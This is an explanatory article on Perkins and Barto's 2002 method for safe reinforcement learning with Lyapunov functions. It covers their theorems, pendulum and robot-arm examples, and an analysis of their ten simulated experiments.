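# Perkins and Barto's "Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning" (2002) and its influence

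## Lyapunov functions and learning agents before 2002

Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto, computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, published *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in December 2002. The paper describes a way to keep a machine safe while it learns by trial and error to control a system such as a pendulum or a robot arm. The designer first finds a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure of how far the system is from its goal, and then allows the learner only actions that reduce this measure. The system then reaches the goal even if the learner chooses badly or at random. Lyapunov functions and trial-and-error learning are both older than the paper, and several researchers had tried to combine them during the 1990s.

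### Reinforcement learning and its risks

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error which actions keep long-run cost low. The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$; for a pendulum, the state is its angle and its angular velocity. The agent picks an action $a_t$ from the set $A(s_t)$ that the state allows, pays a cost $c_t$, and finds the environment in a new state $s_{t+1}$. Chance may play a part in both the cost and the new state, with odds that depend only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each one. Perkins and Barto score a policy by its expected discounted return,

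$$V^\pi = \lim_{\tau\to\infty} E\left\{\sum_{t=0}^{\tau}\gamma^t c_t\right\},$$

where the discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later costs count. The sum is over costs, so a low return is a good one. If every second costs one unit until the system reaches a goal state, and $\gamma = 1$, the return is simply the expected time to the goal.

With Q-learning, a popular RL algorithm, an agent can lower this number without knowing the system's equations. For each state and action, the agent estimates the total cost of taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step, it moves the estimate toward the cost of that step plus the lowest estimate available in the new state. It usually takes the action with the lowest estimate, but it must also explore by trying other actions, because otherwise it would never correct an estimate that is too high.

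By 2002 RL had produced strong results in backgammon, elevator dispatching and option pricing. Perkins and Barto argue that it is harder to use where performance must be acceptable at all times, because control is often poor at the start and exploratory actions can worsen performance even after the agent has learned to perform well. With many algorithms, performance also does not improve steadily during learning. Freezing the policy removes these problems, but the designer may still not know whether the policy is safe in every situation. For some safety criteria, that question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it in all cases.

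Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000) centred their case in *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* on a further difficulty, which arises in tasks with continuous states. No table can hold an estimate for every angle and velocity, so the agent has to use function approximation, such as a neural network, to generalise from some states to others. Q-learning can then diverge, and an agent meant to reach a target at low cost may never reach it.

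### Lyapunov functions

Control engineers had long had a way to prove that a system reaches its target. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov developed it in the late 19th century to study whether systems of differential equations settle down. A ball rolling on a level floor illustrates the method. If the ball has mass $m$ and speed $v$, and friction exerts a constant force $F$ against it, then, ignoring spin, its kinetic energy $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ falls at the rate $Fv$. This rate is positive as long as the ball moves, so the ball must come to rest. The argument doesn't show where the ball stops, but it doesn't require solving the equations of motion.

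A Lyapunov function is any number computed from the state that falls in this way along every path of the system. It may be a physical energy or something more abstract, such as the distance between a robot's current position and the desired one. Engineers use them to check controllers for robot arms, ships, spacecraft and chemical plants.

A control Lyapunov function extends the idea to systems with an input. If the ball has a motor and a brake, the motor can increase its kinetic energy, but whenever the ball is moving, some command reduces it. A controller that always issues such a command will bring the ball to rest, provided that the energy does not fall by ever smaller amounts.

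Finding a suitable Lyapunov function is the hard part. General procedures exist for linear systems and some classes of nonlinear systems, but not for nonlinear systems in general, and the analysis may require the system's complete differential equations.

Perkins and colleagues saw that the two fields had complementary strengths. Lyapunov design guarantees that the system reaches its goal but does not explicitly consider how efficiently it gets there, so a provably stable controller may waste time, fuel or machinery. RL tries to improve efficiency directly but guarantees very little when it uses function approximation.

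Lyapunov methods can be combined with learning because a system can usually descend on the same Lyapunov function in more than one way. The ball with a brake can stop sharply or gently, so a designer who cares about wear on the brake can choose between the two and still be sure that the ball will stop. Perkins and Barto trace this observation back at least to a 1960 survey of Lyapunov methods by Rudolf Kalman and John Bertram. Control theorists had since used this freedom to lower costs or make controllers more robust. Perkins and Barto describe their new contribution as giving the choice to a learning system, whose behaviour matters during learning and whose finished policy the designer cannot simply trust.

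### Attempts at safe learning in the 1990s

The closest forerunner, *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning* (1994), came partly from the same laboratory. Singh, Barto and colleagues wanted a simulated robot to find fast routes through rooms and corridors without hitting the walls. They started from harmonic functions, which solve Laplace's equation and have no local minimum inside the free space, so a robot that always moves downhill on one cannot get stuck before the goal. The function depends on the conditions set at the walls. At a wall, the downhill direction points straight away from it on the "Dirichlet" solution and runs parallel to it on the "Neumann" solution.

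The agent did not choose accelerations. In each state $s$ it chose a mixing number $k(s)$ between 0 and 1, and the robot followed

$$[1-k(s)]\,\pi_D(s) + k(s)\,\pi_N(s),$$

where $\pi_D$ and $\pi_N$ are the directions that the Dirichlet and Neumann solutions give. No such mixture heads into a wall. The robot could stall only where the two directions cancelled exactly, and the algorithm could check for that.

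In a world of two rooms joined by a corridor, Singh and colleagues' agent needed 100 trials to reach a level of performance that Q-learning on raw accelerations took more than 20,000 trials to match. The Q-learning agent also crashed into the walls more than 200 times, though its final routes were 6% better. The safety argument strictly covers only a robot that can change velocity at will. The simulated robot had limited acceleration, and for such a robot Singh and colleagues could say only that their method lowers the risk of a collision.

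Perkins and Barto call this work quite similar to theirs but object that it does not generalise. Harmonic functions for motion planning happen to work well when mixed, but with two arbitrary Lyapunov functions, a mixed step can lower one while raising the other. An agent that keeps changing the mixture may then make no lasting progress on either.

In papers from 1997 and 1998, Manfred Huber and Roderic Grupen had an agent learn which of a robot's low-level feedback controllers to switch on, for tasks that included walking gaits. From the start, they removed every action that would violate a basic safety constraint. Perkins and Barto regard this as close in spirit to their own approach, with the important difference that a descent requirement also ensures that the system reaches its goal. Huber and Grupen require only safety, and a robot can satisfy a safety constraint by standing still forever.

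In *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, a doctoral dissertation from Colorado State University, Kretchmar (2000) warned that a trial-and-error learner controlling a helicopter rotor might crash tens of thousands of helicopters before it found a stable way to fly one. Kretchmar therefore kept a conventional controller in place and let a neural network add a correction to its output. To guarantee stability, Kretchmar used robust control theory, which proves stability for a whole range of possible systems at once. The analysis treats the network's nonlinearity, and the changes in its weights during learning, as uncertainty about the system, and computes how far each weight can move before stability is no longer guaranteed. The network learns within these limits, and when the weights reach them, the program computes new limits.

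Kretchmar's approach can handle dynamics that the designer knows only in part. Perkins and Barto concede that their own method could not easily do this, because it needs an explicit Lyapunov function. They criticize his theory for allowing only limited forms of system and learning agent.

Diana Gordon came to the problem from software verification. In Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, also from 2000, an agent's plan is a finite-state automaton, a finite set of situations with rules for moving between them. A program formally verifies that the plan satisfies a set of constraints, verifies it again each time learning changes it, and repairs it if a constraint fails. Because repeated checking is slow, Gordon proved that certain kinds of change can never break certain classes of constraint and so need no second check, and devised faster incremental checks for other changes. Perkins and Barto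 note that such techniques work best when the number of states is finite. It was still unclear whether they could be useful for continuous systems like pendulums and robot arms. Both Gordon and Kretchmar also had to run their checks while the agent was learning, whereas a designer who builds descent into the actions does the proof once, before learning begins.

### The 2000 technical report

Perkins and Barto credit Sascha Engelbrecht, a postdoctoral researcher associated with the Amherst laboratory, with starting the work that led to the 2002 paper. Their 2000 technical report with Engelbrecht relies on a stability theorem with weak conditions. If the Lyapunov function stays between fixed limits in the region where the system moves, and in every time step has at least some fixed positive probability of falling by at least some fixed amount, then the system reaches the target with probability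 one. This is because enough consecutive falls would exhaust the function's range, and a run of that length is certain to occur eventually, however unlikely it is in any one stretch of time.

Perkins and colleagues built three controllers on this theorem under the name StaRL, for "stable reinforcement learning". They differ in how much freedom the learner has:

- StaRL1 allows the learner only actions that lower the Lyapunov function by a minimum amount. The system reaches the target within a bounded time.
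- StaRL2 allows any action that does not raise the function. At each step there is also a fixed chance that a safe controller, one that always descends, takes over for that step.
- StaRL3 puts no Lyapunov constraint on the learner at all and relies entirely on the random turns of the safe controller.

StaRL3 can be much slower than StaRL2 in the worst case. Suppose ten descending steps are enough to cover the whole range of the function, and the safe controller acts on half of all steps. Under the worst learner behavior the rules permit, StaRL2 needs twenty steps on average, because the learner cannot undo the safe controller's progress. StaRL3 needs 2,046 steps on average, because the safe controller must act ten times in a row. StaRL3 also does not guarantee that a system will stay near a target after reaching it, so it does not carry over directly to tasks such as holding a machine at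 a set point.

Perkins and Barto tested their approach on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up close to vertical in the shortest time, with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The controller has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy, so the negative of its mechanical energy serves as the Lyapunov function. Torque in the direction of motion adds energy and so lowers the function. Always applying full torque in that direction does not guarantee that the pendulum will reach the goal, because the torque can nearly balance gravity and leave the pendulum with almost no acceleration. The safe controller, which they called MEA (modified energy ascent), switches to a different torque near such points.

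The experimenters trained each design with Q-learning in 20 independent runs of 100,000 learning trials each. At intervals they switched off learning and exploration to test the current policy. In the main comparison, the learner in StaRL2 and StaRL3 was in control 99% of the time. Early on, StaRL1 and StaRL2 performed almost identically and StaRL3 was much worse. By the last test trials, StaRL3 swung the pendulum up fastest, about 6% faster than MEA alone. It led only with exploration switched off; in the late learning trials it still did worse than the constrained designs.

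That is a small gain after 100,000 trials, and the constrained learners had also overtaken MEA, so the freedom to ignore the Lyapunov function added less than 6%. Perkins and colleagues still treated the loss of final performance as a problem to solve. One idea was to use StaRL3 and shrink the safe controller's share of the turns toward zero over the trials, so that every trial keeps its guarantee while the learner ends up unconstrained.

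The 2002 paper adopted StaRL1's principle of descent at every step as its main proposal. Perkins and Barto had already presented the approach at a machine learning conference in *Lyapunov-Constrained Action Sets for Reinforcement Learning* (2001). Perkins's doctoral thesis, *Lyapunov Methods for Safe Intelligent Agent Design*, also dates from 2002.

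## The 2002 method and what its theorems guarantee

Perkins and Barto treat the agent as a black box that may be learning, following an old policy or acting at random, so their method requires no analysis of the learner. The designer chooses only $A(s)$, the set of actions open to the agent in each state $s$, so that every possible sequence of actions from these sets is acceptable.

In most of Perkins and Barto's designs, an action is a control law, a fixed rule that sets the motor torque from the current state. Each control law the agent picks runs the machine for a short time, often one second, before the agent picks again. Two control laws that each settle a system on their own can fail to settle it when an agent alternates between them, so the designer looks for a single Lyapunov function that all of the control laws lower.

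### Five properties

Perkins and Barto define five properties that a designer might want to prove. Each concerns a set of states $T$:

1. Remain in $T$: if the system starts in $T$, it is in $T$ at every later step.
2. Reach $T$: from any initial state, the system enters $T$ at some step.
3. Reach and remain in $T$: from some step onward, the system is always in $T$.
4. Infinite time in $T$: the system is in $T$ at infinitely many steps, so it always comes back if it leaves.
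5. Converge to $T$: the distance $\delta_T(s_t)$ tends to zero, where $\delta_T$ is zero inside $T$ and positive outside.

Each property can hold with certainty or with probability 1, where the probability is over the starting state, the environment and the agent's own random choices. $T$ might be a set of safe states for Remain and a set of goal states for Reach. A system that halves its distance to $T$ at every step converges to $T$ without ever reaching it. The fourth property suits systems that no controller can keep in $T$ permanently. For example, a pendulum under random Gaussian pushes will eventually leave the region around upright, but a controller can keep bringing it back.

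In computer science, a "safety" property requires that bad things never happen, and a "liveness" property requires that good things eventually do (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, *Control Barrier Functions*, 2019). Remain is a safety property in this sense, and Reach is a liveness property.

All five are undecidable in general for systems with infinitely many states, since even simple-looking continuous systems can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The theorems below avoid this obstacle because they give only sufficient conditions. Meeting the conditions proves the guarantee, which may or may not hold if a designer can't meet them.

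### The two theorems

Let $L$ be a function of the state that is positive everywhere outside $T$, and let $\Delta$ be a fixed positive number.

Theorem 1. Suppose that for every state $s$ outside $T$, every action in $A(s)$ and every next state $s'$ that could result, either $s'$ is in $T$ or $L(s) - L(s') \ge \Delta$. Then from any state $s_t$ outside $T$, the system enters $T$ within $k = \lceil L(s_t)/\Delta \rceil$ steps, where the brackets mean rounding up.

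The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that $k$ steps pass and the system has not entered $T$. Each step lowered $L$ by at least $\Delta$, so

$$L(s_{t+k}) \le L(s_t) - k\Delta \le 0.$$

But $L$ is positive outside $T$, so the system must be in $T$ after all.

The condition covers every allowed action, so the proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among them. The proof also requires $L$ to fall by at least the fixed amount $\Delta$ at each step, because if $L$ only halved each time, it would stay positive forever.

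Theorem 1 also guarantees that, until the system enters $T$, it stays in states where $L$ is no higher than at the start. Perkins and Barto suggest that this can serve as a notion of safety, because the system cannot stray too far from the goal. However, the theorem compares only the states in which the agent makes a choice, so a fast machine could swing far out and back in the second between choices. In their noise-free pendulum and robot arm, the bound also holds between choices, because the Lyapunov-based control laws never let $L$ rise during that second.

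Random disturbances can make certain descent impossible. Theorem 2 asks for less.

By Theorem 2, the system enters $T$ with probability 1 if two conditions hold. First, $L$ never exceeds some number $U$ outside $T$. Second, at every step outside $T$, whatever happened before, the agent has probability at least $q > 0$ of choosing an action that, with probability at least $p > 0$, brings the system into $T$ or lowers $L$ by at least $\Delta$. Under the same conditions, the probability that the system has not entered $T$ within $k$ steps has an upper bound that decays exponentially in $k$.

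For the proof, let $n = \lceil U/\Delta \rceil$. By the argument for Theorem 1, $n$ descents in a row bring the system into $T$ from anywhere. The chance of such a run in any block of $n$ steps is at least $(pq)^n$, so the chance that $m$ blocks go by without one is at most

$$\left(1-(pq)^n\right)^m,$$

which tends to zero as $m$ grows.

An earlier version of this theorem, in the 2000 technical report, used a single probability of descent. The 2002 version splits this probability into $q$, which depends on the agent, and $p$, which depends on the environment. The upper limit $U$ on $L$ is necessary because nothing restricts the other steps, so the agent may undo all its progress. Without the limit, the number of descents it then needs could grow indefinitely.

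Perkins and Barto acknowledge that a global upper bound on the Lyapunov function is unusual in work on stochastic stability, but they found it easy to check in their examples. A more common condition, the supermartingale property, requires that the expected value of $L$ at the next state be no higher than its current value. They left for future work the problem of adapting such conditions to learning agents.

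### The pendulum

The first example is again a pendulum with a weak motor. The pendulum has length one and mass one and swings without friction under gravity of strength one. If $\theta$ is its angle from upright and $u$ is the motor torque, then

$$\ddot\theta = \sin\theta + u, \qquad |u| \le 0.225.$$

Holding the pendulum horizontal would take a torque of 1, but this motor can hold it still only up to about 13 degrees from hanging straight down. The goal is to bring it almost to rest near upright as quickly as possible, with angle and velocity together no more than 0.01 from zero.

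The mechanical energy of the pendulum is

$$E = 1 + \cos\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\dot\theta^2.$$

The pendulum's energy $E$ is 0 when it hangs at rest and 2 when it stands upright at rest. Without torque the energy stays constant, and a pendulum with energy exactly 2 swings up and approaches upright ever more slowly. The agent only has to raise the energy to 2 and can then switch off the motor, so Perkins and Barto let $T$ be the set of states with energy 2 and set $L = 2 - E$.

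The rate of change of the energy is

$$\dot E = -\dot\theta\sin\theta + \dot\theta\ddot\theta = \dot\theta u.$$

The gravity terms cancel, so only torque changes the energy, and torque has no effect on it at the instant the pendulum reverses. Control engineers already knew this approach. In *Swinging Up a Pendulum by Energy Control*, Åström and Furuta (1996) analysed a pendulum driven by accelerating its pivot, which cannot change the energy when the pendulum reverses or when it is horizontal.

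Full torque in the direction of motion does not guarantee a fixed gain $\Delta$ per step, because a slow pendulum can stall where that torque balances gravity, about 13 degrees from vertical. MEA, the "modified energy ascent" law from the 2000 report, halves the torque when the speed is below 0.1 and the angle is within about 3.3 degrees of such a balance point. Half the torque balances gravity at about 6.5 degrees, well outside that zone, so gravity exceeds the halved torque within the zone, and the pendulum soon stops and swings back.

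Perkins and colleagues had shown in 2000 why this is enough. If the acceleration is always at least $\alpha$ in size, the velocity crosses the range from $-h$ to $h$ in at most $2h/\alpha$ seconds. For a small enough $h$, this takes up only a small part of each second. During the rest, the pendulum moves at speed $h$ or more and the torque adds energy. The energy gained over one second therefore has a positive minimum that does not depend on the starting state.

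In the strictest design, the agent chooses only between MEA with a maximum torque of 0.225 and MEA with half that maximum. Both actions meet the condition of Theorem 1, so the pendulum is guaranteed to reach energy 2. If the motor then stays off, the pendulum enters the goal region, remains there and converges to upright. Its energy never exceeds 2, which also limits its angular speed to 2. Perkins and Barto count this as a safety guarantee, since too much energy could damage equipment or cause dangerously fast motion. However, the energy limit can rule out the fastest routes. On Åström and Furuta's pendulum, for example, the minimum-time strategies overshoot the required energy and then brake.

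Perkins and Barto prove that a minimum gain $\Delta$ exists but give no value for it. From the hanging start $L = 2$, so Theorem 1 gives a limit of $2/\Delta$ steps. A minimum gain of 0.05, for example, would give 40 steps, or 40 seconds. The true minimum is much smaller. From rest, the weaker control law adds only about 0.006 to the energy in the first second, so the guaranteed limit is more than 300 seconds, but it holds for any agent, including the worst one possible.

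A looser design adds two actions, constant torque of $+0.225$ and of $-0.225$. The agent can now fail, because if it keeps choosing the same constant torque, the pendulum cycles without ever reaching energy 2. During learning, however, the agent picks a random action with probability 0.1 at each step, so Theorem 2 applies.

Perkins and Barto set $q = 0.1$ and $p = 1$. This $q$ is too high, because only two of the four actions guarantee descent, and a random choice among the four ensures a probability of only 0.05. The conclusion survives, since any positive $q$ will do. But with the illustrative $\Delta$ of 0.05, the proof relies on 40 descents in a row, and the lower bound on their probability is

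$$0.05^{40} \approx 9 \times 10^{-53}.$$

Setting $q = 0.1$ would give $10^{-40}$, which is no more useful, so in practice Theorem 2 gives no time limit for this agent. The constant torques can raise $L$ because each one works against the motion when the pendulum swings the other way. If they could never raise $L$, as in StaRL2, the average wait would be at most 800 steps.

The guarantee for this looser design also depends on exploration. When the experimenters switch off random actions to test what the agent has learned, $q$ may be zero, so the guarantee no longer holds. The agent in this design is no longer a complete black box, because the designer has to know that it explores.

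### The robot arm and the fallback rule

A designer may have several useful controllers, only one of which is certain to lower $L$. Perkins and Barto faced this situation with a simulated three-link arm, whose state consists of three joint angles and three joint velocities. The task was to bring the arm to rest, fully extended and horizontal, using little time and torque.

All their controllers for the arm start with feedback linearization, which uses part of the torque to cancel gravity and the forces that the links exert on one another, so that each joint accelerates as commanded. For this simplified system, linear-quadratic regulation, a standard method, produces a controller, $A_1$, that moves the arm to the target. It also produces a quadratic function of the state, $L_{\text{arm}}$, that decreases everywhere outside the target set while $A_1$ controls the arm.

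Four other controllers give the agent more options. One moves the arm toward the target faster than $A_1$, and one does so more gently. The other two move the arm to postures with the outer links folded in, rather than to the target. Folding reduces the arm's moment of inertia, so the first joint can swing it with less torque. None of the four always lowers $L_{\text{arm}}$.

Perkins and Barto turn any such controller $C$ into a safe action with a fallback rule:

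$$LD(C) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } L_{\text{arm}} \ge 0.1 \text{ and } C \text{ gives } \tfrac{d}{dt}L_{\text{arm}} \le -0.1,\\ A_1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The rule applies at every moment of the one-second action. While $C$ lowers $L_{\text{arm}}$ fast enough, it controls the arm. When it doesn't, or when the arm is close to the target, $A_1$ takes over. Without noise, each action therefore either brings the arm into the target set or lowers $L_{\text{arm}}$ by at least a fixed amount, so Theorem 1 applies. The agent can use a controller that would take the arm to the wrong place, for as long as that controller lowers $L_{\text{arm}}$ fast enough.

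Perkins and Barto also consider an arm with random disturbances to its joint positions. With some positive probability, the disturbance is small enough that one second of control achieves at least half the noise-free descent. This holds for $A_1$ and all four modified controllers, so $q = 1$ and the agent's choices again do not matter. Theorem 2 also requires an upper limit on $L_{\text{arm}}$. Stops limit the joint angles, and every controller brakes a joint that moves fast enough, so an arm that starts at rest can reach only a bounded range of states.

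### Assumptions and replies

The method requires the designer to know a suitable Lyapunov function. *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that engineers have procedures for constructing one for important classes of robots, including arms and walkers. Automated methods have since appeared, but *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) still describes constructing one as hard work that takes skill and experience.

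Perkins and Barto recommend their method mainly for bringing a system to a region, keeping it there or making it follow a path, problems that Lyapunov design already suits. They accept that the descent requirement may exclude safe policies that perform better. Where a Lyapunov function is available, they expect the guarantees and the ability to solve new kinds of problems to outweigh these drawbacks.

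The method also assumes that $L$ measures the danger. This is reasonable for a pendulum whose main hazard is excess energy. It fails for a robot driving toward a charger behind a pillar if $L$ is the distance to the charger, because driving straight into the pillar lowers $L$ at every step. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, define a safe system as one that never enters an unsafe set. By that definition, Theorem 1 makes the robot safe only if every unsafe state lies outside the level set where it starts. Ames and colleagues make the same point about level sets, and add that requiring $L to decrease is stricter than safety requires, because the system can then never leave any smaller level set it enters.

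If the designer removes every action that hits the pillar, the robot may no longer be guaranteed to reach the charger. Suppose the robot is touching a round pillar at the point farthest from the charger. Any straight move that avoids the pillar takes the robot farther from the charger, so none of the remaining actions lowers $L$.

Choosing a better $L$ doesn't fully solve the problem. *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (Matias and Silvestre, 2025) cites a proof that no single function combining the two requirements can bring a system to a point from every starting point while keeping it out of a bounded obstacle. Some functions come close, leaving only unstable points where the system can stall. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2020) points out that in other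 cases a system may be unable to reach the target without crossing an unsafe region.

The most awkward assumption for a paper on safe learning is that the designer knows the system's dynamics. Perkins and Barto used the equations of the pendulum and the arm to prove descent, and the fallback rule needs them at every moment to compute how fast $L_{\text{arm}}$ would fall. They admit that when the dynamics are known, the agent doesn't strictly need to learn on the real machine. It could learn in simulation, where a crash does no damage. This makes the case for safety during learning much weaker, though a designer might still want proof that the finished policy is safe, which the constraint would provide.

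The case is stronger when the designer knows the system well enough to prove descent but not well enough to simulate it accurately. Perkins and Barto point out that Lyapunov methods tolerate some errors in the model. For example, if the pendulum has friction with coefficient $b$, its energy changes at the rate $\dot\theta(u - b\dot\theta)$. Its speed stays below 2 until its energy reaches 2, so a designer who knows only that $b$ is below about 0.056 can still prove that the weaker MEA law, with its torque of 0.1125, adds energy whenever the pendulum moves. The final stage tolerates less error, because with any friction, a pendulum that coasts from energy 2 falls short of upright.

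Perkins and Barto propose to extend the method with robust control Lyapunov functions, each of which works for a whole class of systems. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), for example, defines them for systems with an unknown disturbance whose size has a known limit. If an agent knows only that it will face some system from the class, learning on the real machine is useful because the agent can adapt to that particular system. Perkins and Barto conjecture that essentially the same approach will yield a safe agent if a designer can find a robust control Lyapunov function for the class.

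The proof of Theorem 1 supports the conjecture, since it already covers every next state that could result from an action. If the designer included the next states possible under every system in the class, the same proof would apply. The hard part would be choosing the actions. Each must lower the same function by at least $\Delta$ on every system in the class, and the agent needs at least two such actions in some states to have anything to learn. A wider class would probably leave fewer of them. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) states that this kind of safe learning is impossible without some assumptions about the dynamics.

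## What the constraint gained and cost in ten simulated experiments

The theorems guarantee only a minimum level of performance, so Perkins and Barto ran ten simulated experiments to see how well agents would do in practice: four on swinging up a pendulum, two on balancing a pendulum under random disturbances, and four on the robot arm.

### The common design

All the agents learned with Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning. Sarsa updates its estimates using the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the lowest estimate available in the new state. Sarsa's estimates therefore account for the agent's random actions. λ, here 0.8, sets how far back each correction reaches. Without discounting, the latest action gets the full correction, and each earlier action gets 0.8 of the correction given to the one after it, so the next two get 0.8 and 0.64.

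Perkins and Barto used CMAC for function approximation. In *RL FAQ*, Richard Sutton, who wrote a textbook on RL with Barto, prefers the name "tile coding" for essentially the same idea. For the pendulum, ten overlapping grids of 24 by 24 tiles cover the range of angles and velocities, each shifted by a random amount. Every tile has a weight, and the estimate for a state is the sum of the weights of the ten tiles that contain it. Nearby states share tiles, so what the agent learns in one state also changes its estimates for neighbouring ones. According to Sutton, Sarsa(λ) is stable with this kind of approximation, unlike Q-learning, although the known bounds on its error are weak.

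Each experiment consisted of 25 independent runs. In learning trials, the agent chose a random action 10% of the time and otherwise the action with the lowest estimated cost. These trials show what a real machine would go through during training. In test trials, Perkins and Barto turned off learning and random actions, which shows how good the policy would be if training stopped at that point.

### Swinging up the pendulum

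Experiments 1 to 4 use the pendulum with the weak motor. Every trial starts with the pendulum hanging at rest and ends after 900 seconds if it has not reached the goal, which is about 50 times as long as a swing-up needs. Each run had 20,000 learning trials, with a test trial after each one. The four designs take away the designer's knowledge step by step:

- In Experiment 1, the agent chooses between the full-strength and half-strength versions of MEA, the control law that always raises the pendulum's energy. Every action therefore lowers the Lyapunov function.
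- In Experiment 2, the agent can also choose a constant torque in either direction, which may lower the energy.
- In Experiment 3, the agent has only the two constant torques.
- In Experiment 4, the agent has the constant torques and a linear controller that can catch the pendulum near upright and hold it there. The motor no longer switches off when the energy reaches 2, so the agent must manage the final approach itself.

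Perkins and Barto added the linear controller because an agent with constant torques alone found it extremely difficult to hit the small goal region.

| | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 | Exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten test trials that reached the goal | 100% | 96.0% | 82.4% | 50.4% |
| Mean time, first ten learning trials | 25.4 s | 35.8 s | 62.1 s | 317 s |
| Mean time, first ten test trials | 25.4 s | 70.7 s | 222 s | 584 s |
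| Mean time, last 1,000 learning trials | 21.2 s | 21.0 s | 21.4 s | 22.3 s |
| Mean time, last 1,000 test trials | 21.0 s | 19.8 s | 19.5 s | 18.7 s |
| Longest learning trial | 34.6 s | 80.9 s | 171 s | timeout |
| Longest test trial | 35.2 s | timeout | timeout | timeout |

In Experiment 1, the agent reached the goal in all one million trials. It was useful from the start. Its first ten trials averaged 25.4 seconds, close to the 24.83 seconds that full-strength MEA takes alone. Its worst trial took 35.2 seconds, far below the guaranteed limit of more than 300 seconds. The agent in Experiment 4 spent nearly an hour of simulated time on its first ten learning trials, compared with about four minutes in Experiment 1.

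Perkins and Barto describe this initial advantage as an order of magnitude. It can't all be due to the descent requirement, because Experiments 1 and 4 also differ in their control laws, goal sets and methods of counting costs.

Experiment 2 makes a better comparison, because its agent had both versions of MEA and only two more actions. Even so, 10 of its first 250 test trials timed out. If each of these counts as 900 seconds, the other 240 averaged about 36 seconds, so the ten failures account for most of the gap between the two experiments in early testing. Perkins and Barto conclude that good performance at all times in this domain requires descent itself, not just the inclusion of actions based on Lyapunov analysis.

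The word "requires" is slightly too strong for the evidence. During learning, the agent in Experiment 2 never took longer than 80.9 seconds, and the agent in Experiment 3 never took longer than 171 seconds, even though it had no version of MEA and no guarantee of reaching the goal. Both timed out only in test trials, when they had stopped acting at random. In a system without noise, a fixed policy that brings the pendulum back to an earlier state will repeat the same motion forever, and an occasional random action can break the loop. A rule that handed control to MEA after a minute would also have prevented the timeouts. The comparison does show that having good actions available is not enough if the agent can also settle on bad ones.

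The disadvantage of the constraint appears in the final test trials, where the order is reversed. The agent in Experiment 1 was 15% faster than full-strength MEA but took 12% longer than the agent in Experiment 4.

One reason is that the descent requirement forbids torque against the motion, even though opposing the motion can be faster. The pendulum gains energy at the rate $\dot\theta u$, so it gains very little while moving slowly, as it must whenever it reverses direction. Torque in the direction of motion prolongs this slow phase because it helps hold the rising pendulum up against gravity.

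Suppose the pendulum is 30 degrees from hanging straight down and still rising at a speed of 0.2. With full torque in the direction of motion, it takes about 1.1 seconds to stop and fall back to the same point, and it gains about 0.03 in energy. If the motor instead pushes toward the bottom the whole time, the pendulum returns in about half the time with its energy unchanged. Over a swing of this size, full torque in the direction of motion adds an average of about 0.04 in the half second saved, which is more than the 0.03 given up by turning quickly. The agent in Experiment 1 could get part of this benefit by switching to half-strength MEA near the reversal, which lets gravity turn the pendulum sooner.

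The other reason is that the agent in Experiment 4 could keep accelerating the pendulum during the final approach and then brake. In Experiments 1 to 3, the pendulum coasts upward once its energy reaches 2, which takes about 6.3 seconds from the bottom of the swing to the goal region. This advantage comes from Experiment 4's different goal set, so the difference of 1.2 seconds (about 6%) between Experiments 1 and 2 is a better measure of the time the descent requirement itself added.

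With random actions switched on, Experiment 4 lost its lead over Experiment 1 even at the end of training, averaging 22.3 seconds in its last learning trials against 21.2. A random action delays the constrained agent very little, since both of its actions make progress. Perkins and colleagues had found a similar reversal in their 2000 tests with Q-learning. The agent in Experiment 2, however, kept a slight lead over the constrained agent, averaging 21.0 seconds in the last learning trials. For a machine that keeps exploring while it works, the descent requirement was therefore a clear advantage early in training but made trials about 1% longer by the end.

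The simulator's cap on the pendulum's angular speed bears more directly on physical safety. Perkins and Barto report that the cap, set at 6, mattered only for the worst-behaved naive agents, some of which learned policies that would otherwise have driven the speed toward infinity. At a speed of 6, the kinetic energy alone is 18, nine times the total energy needed to stand upright. In Experiment 1, the speed could never exceed 2.

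### Balancing under random disturbances

In Experiments 5 and 6, random disturbances shift the pendulum's angle, with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) over one second. The task has no end point, and each trial lasts 999 seconds. The agent is penalized one unit for every second the pendulum is more than 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) from upright. The agents choose an action every 0.3 seconds because pilot experiments showed that once per second was not often enough.

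The agent in Experiment 5 chose among three control laws that differed only near upright, where one applied full torque in one direction, another applied full torque in the other direction, and the third applied none. Everywhere else, all three used MEA when the pendulum's energy was below 2 and braked the pendulum when it was above 2, so the agent only had to learn to balance. In Experiment 6, the agent chose among the same three torques in every state, so it also had to learn to swing the pendulum up.

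In the first test trial, the pendulum spent 468 seconds away from upright in Experiment 5 and 922 seconds in Experiment 6. The agent in Experiment 5 did most of its learning within the first few tens of trials. In Experiment 6, the pendulum never came near upright in some test trials, even after 200 learning trials. Over the last 100 test trials, however, the average time away from upright was 193 seconds in Experiment 5 and 203 seconds in Experiment 6. Perkins and Barto describe this difference as on the edge of statistical significance. Both agents did far better than the best single control law, which left the pendulum away from upright for about 570 seconds.

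The restricted design showed no lasting loss here, probably because a pendulum falling from near upright already has an energy close to 2, so the built-in law has little to correct and rarely interferes with the agent.

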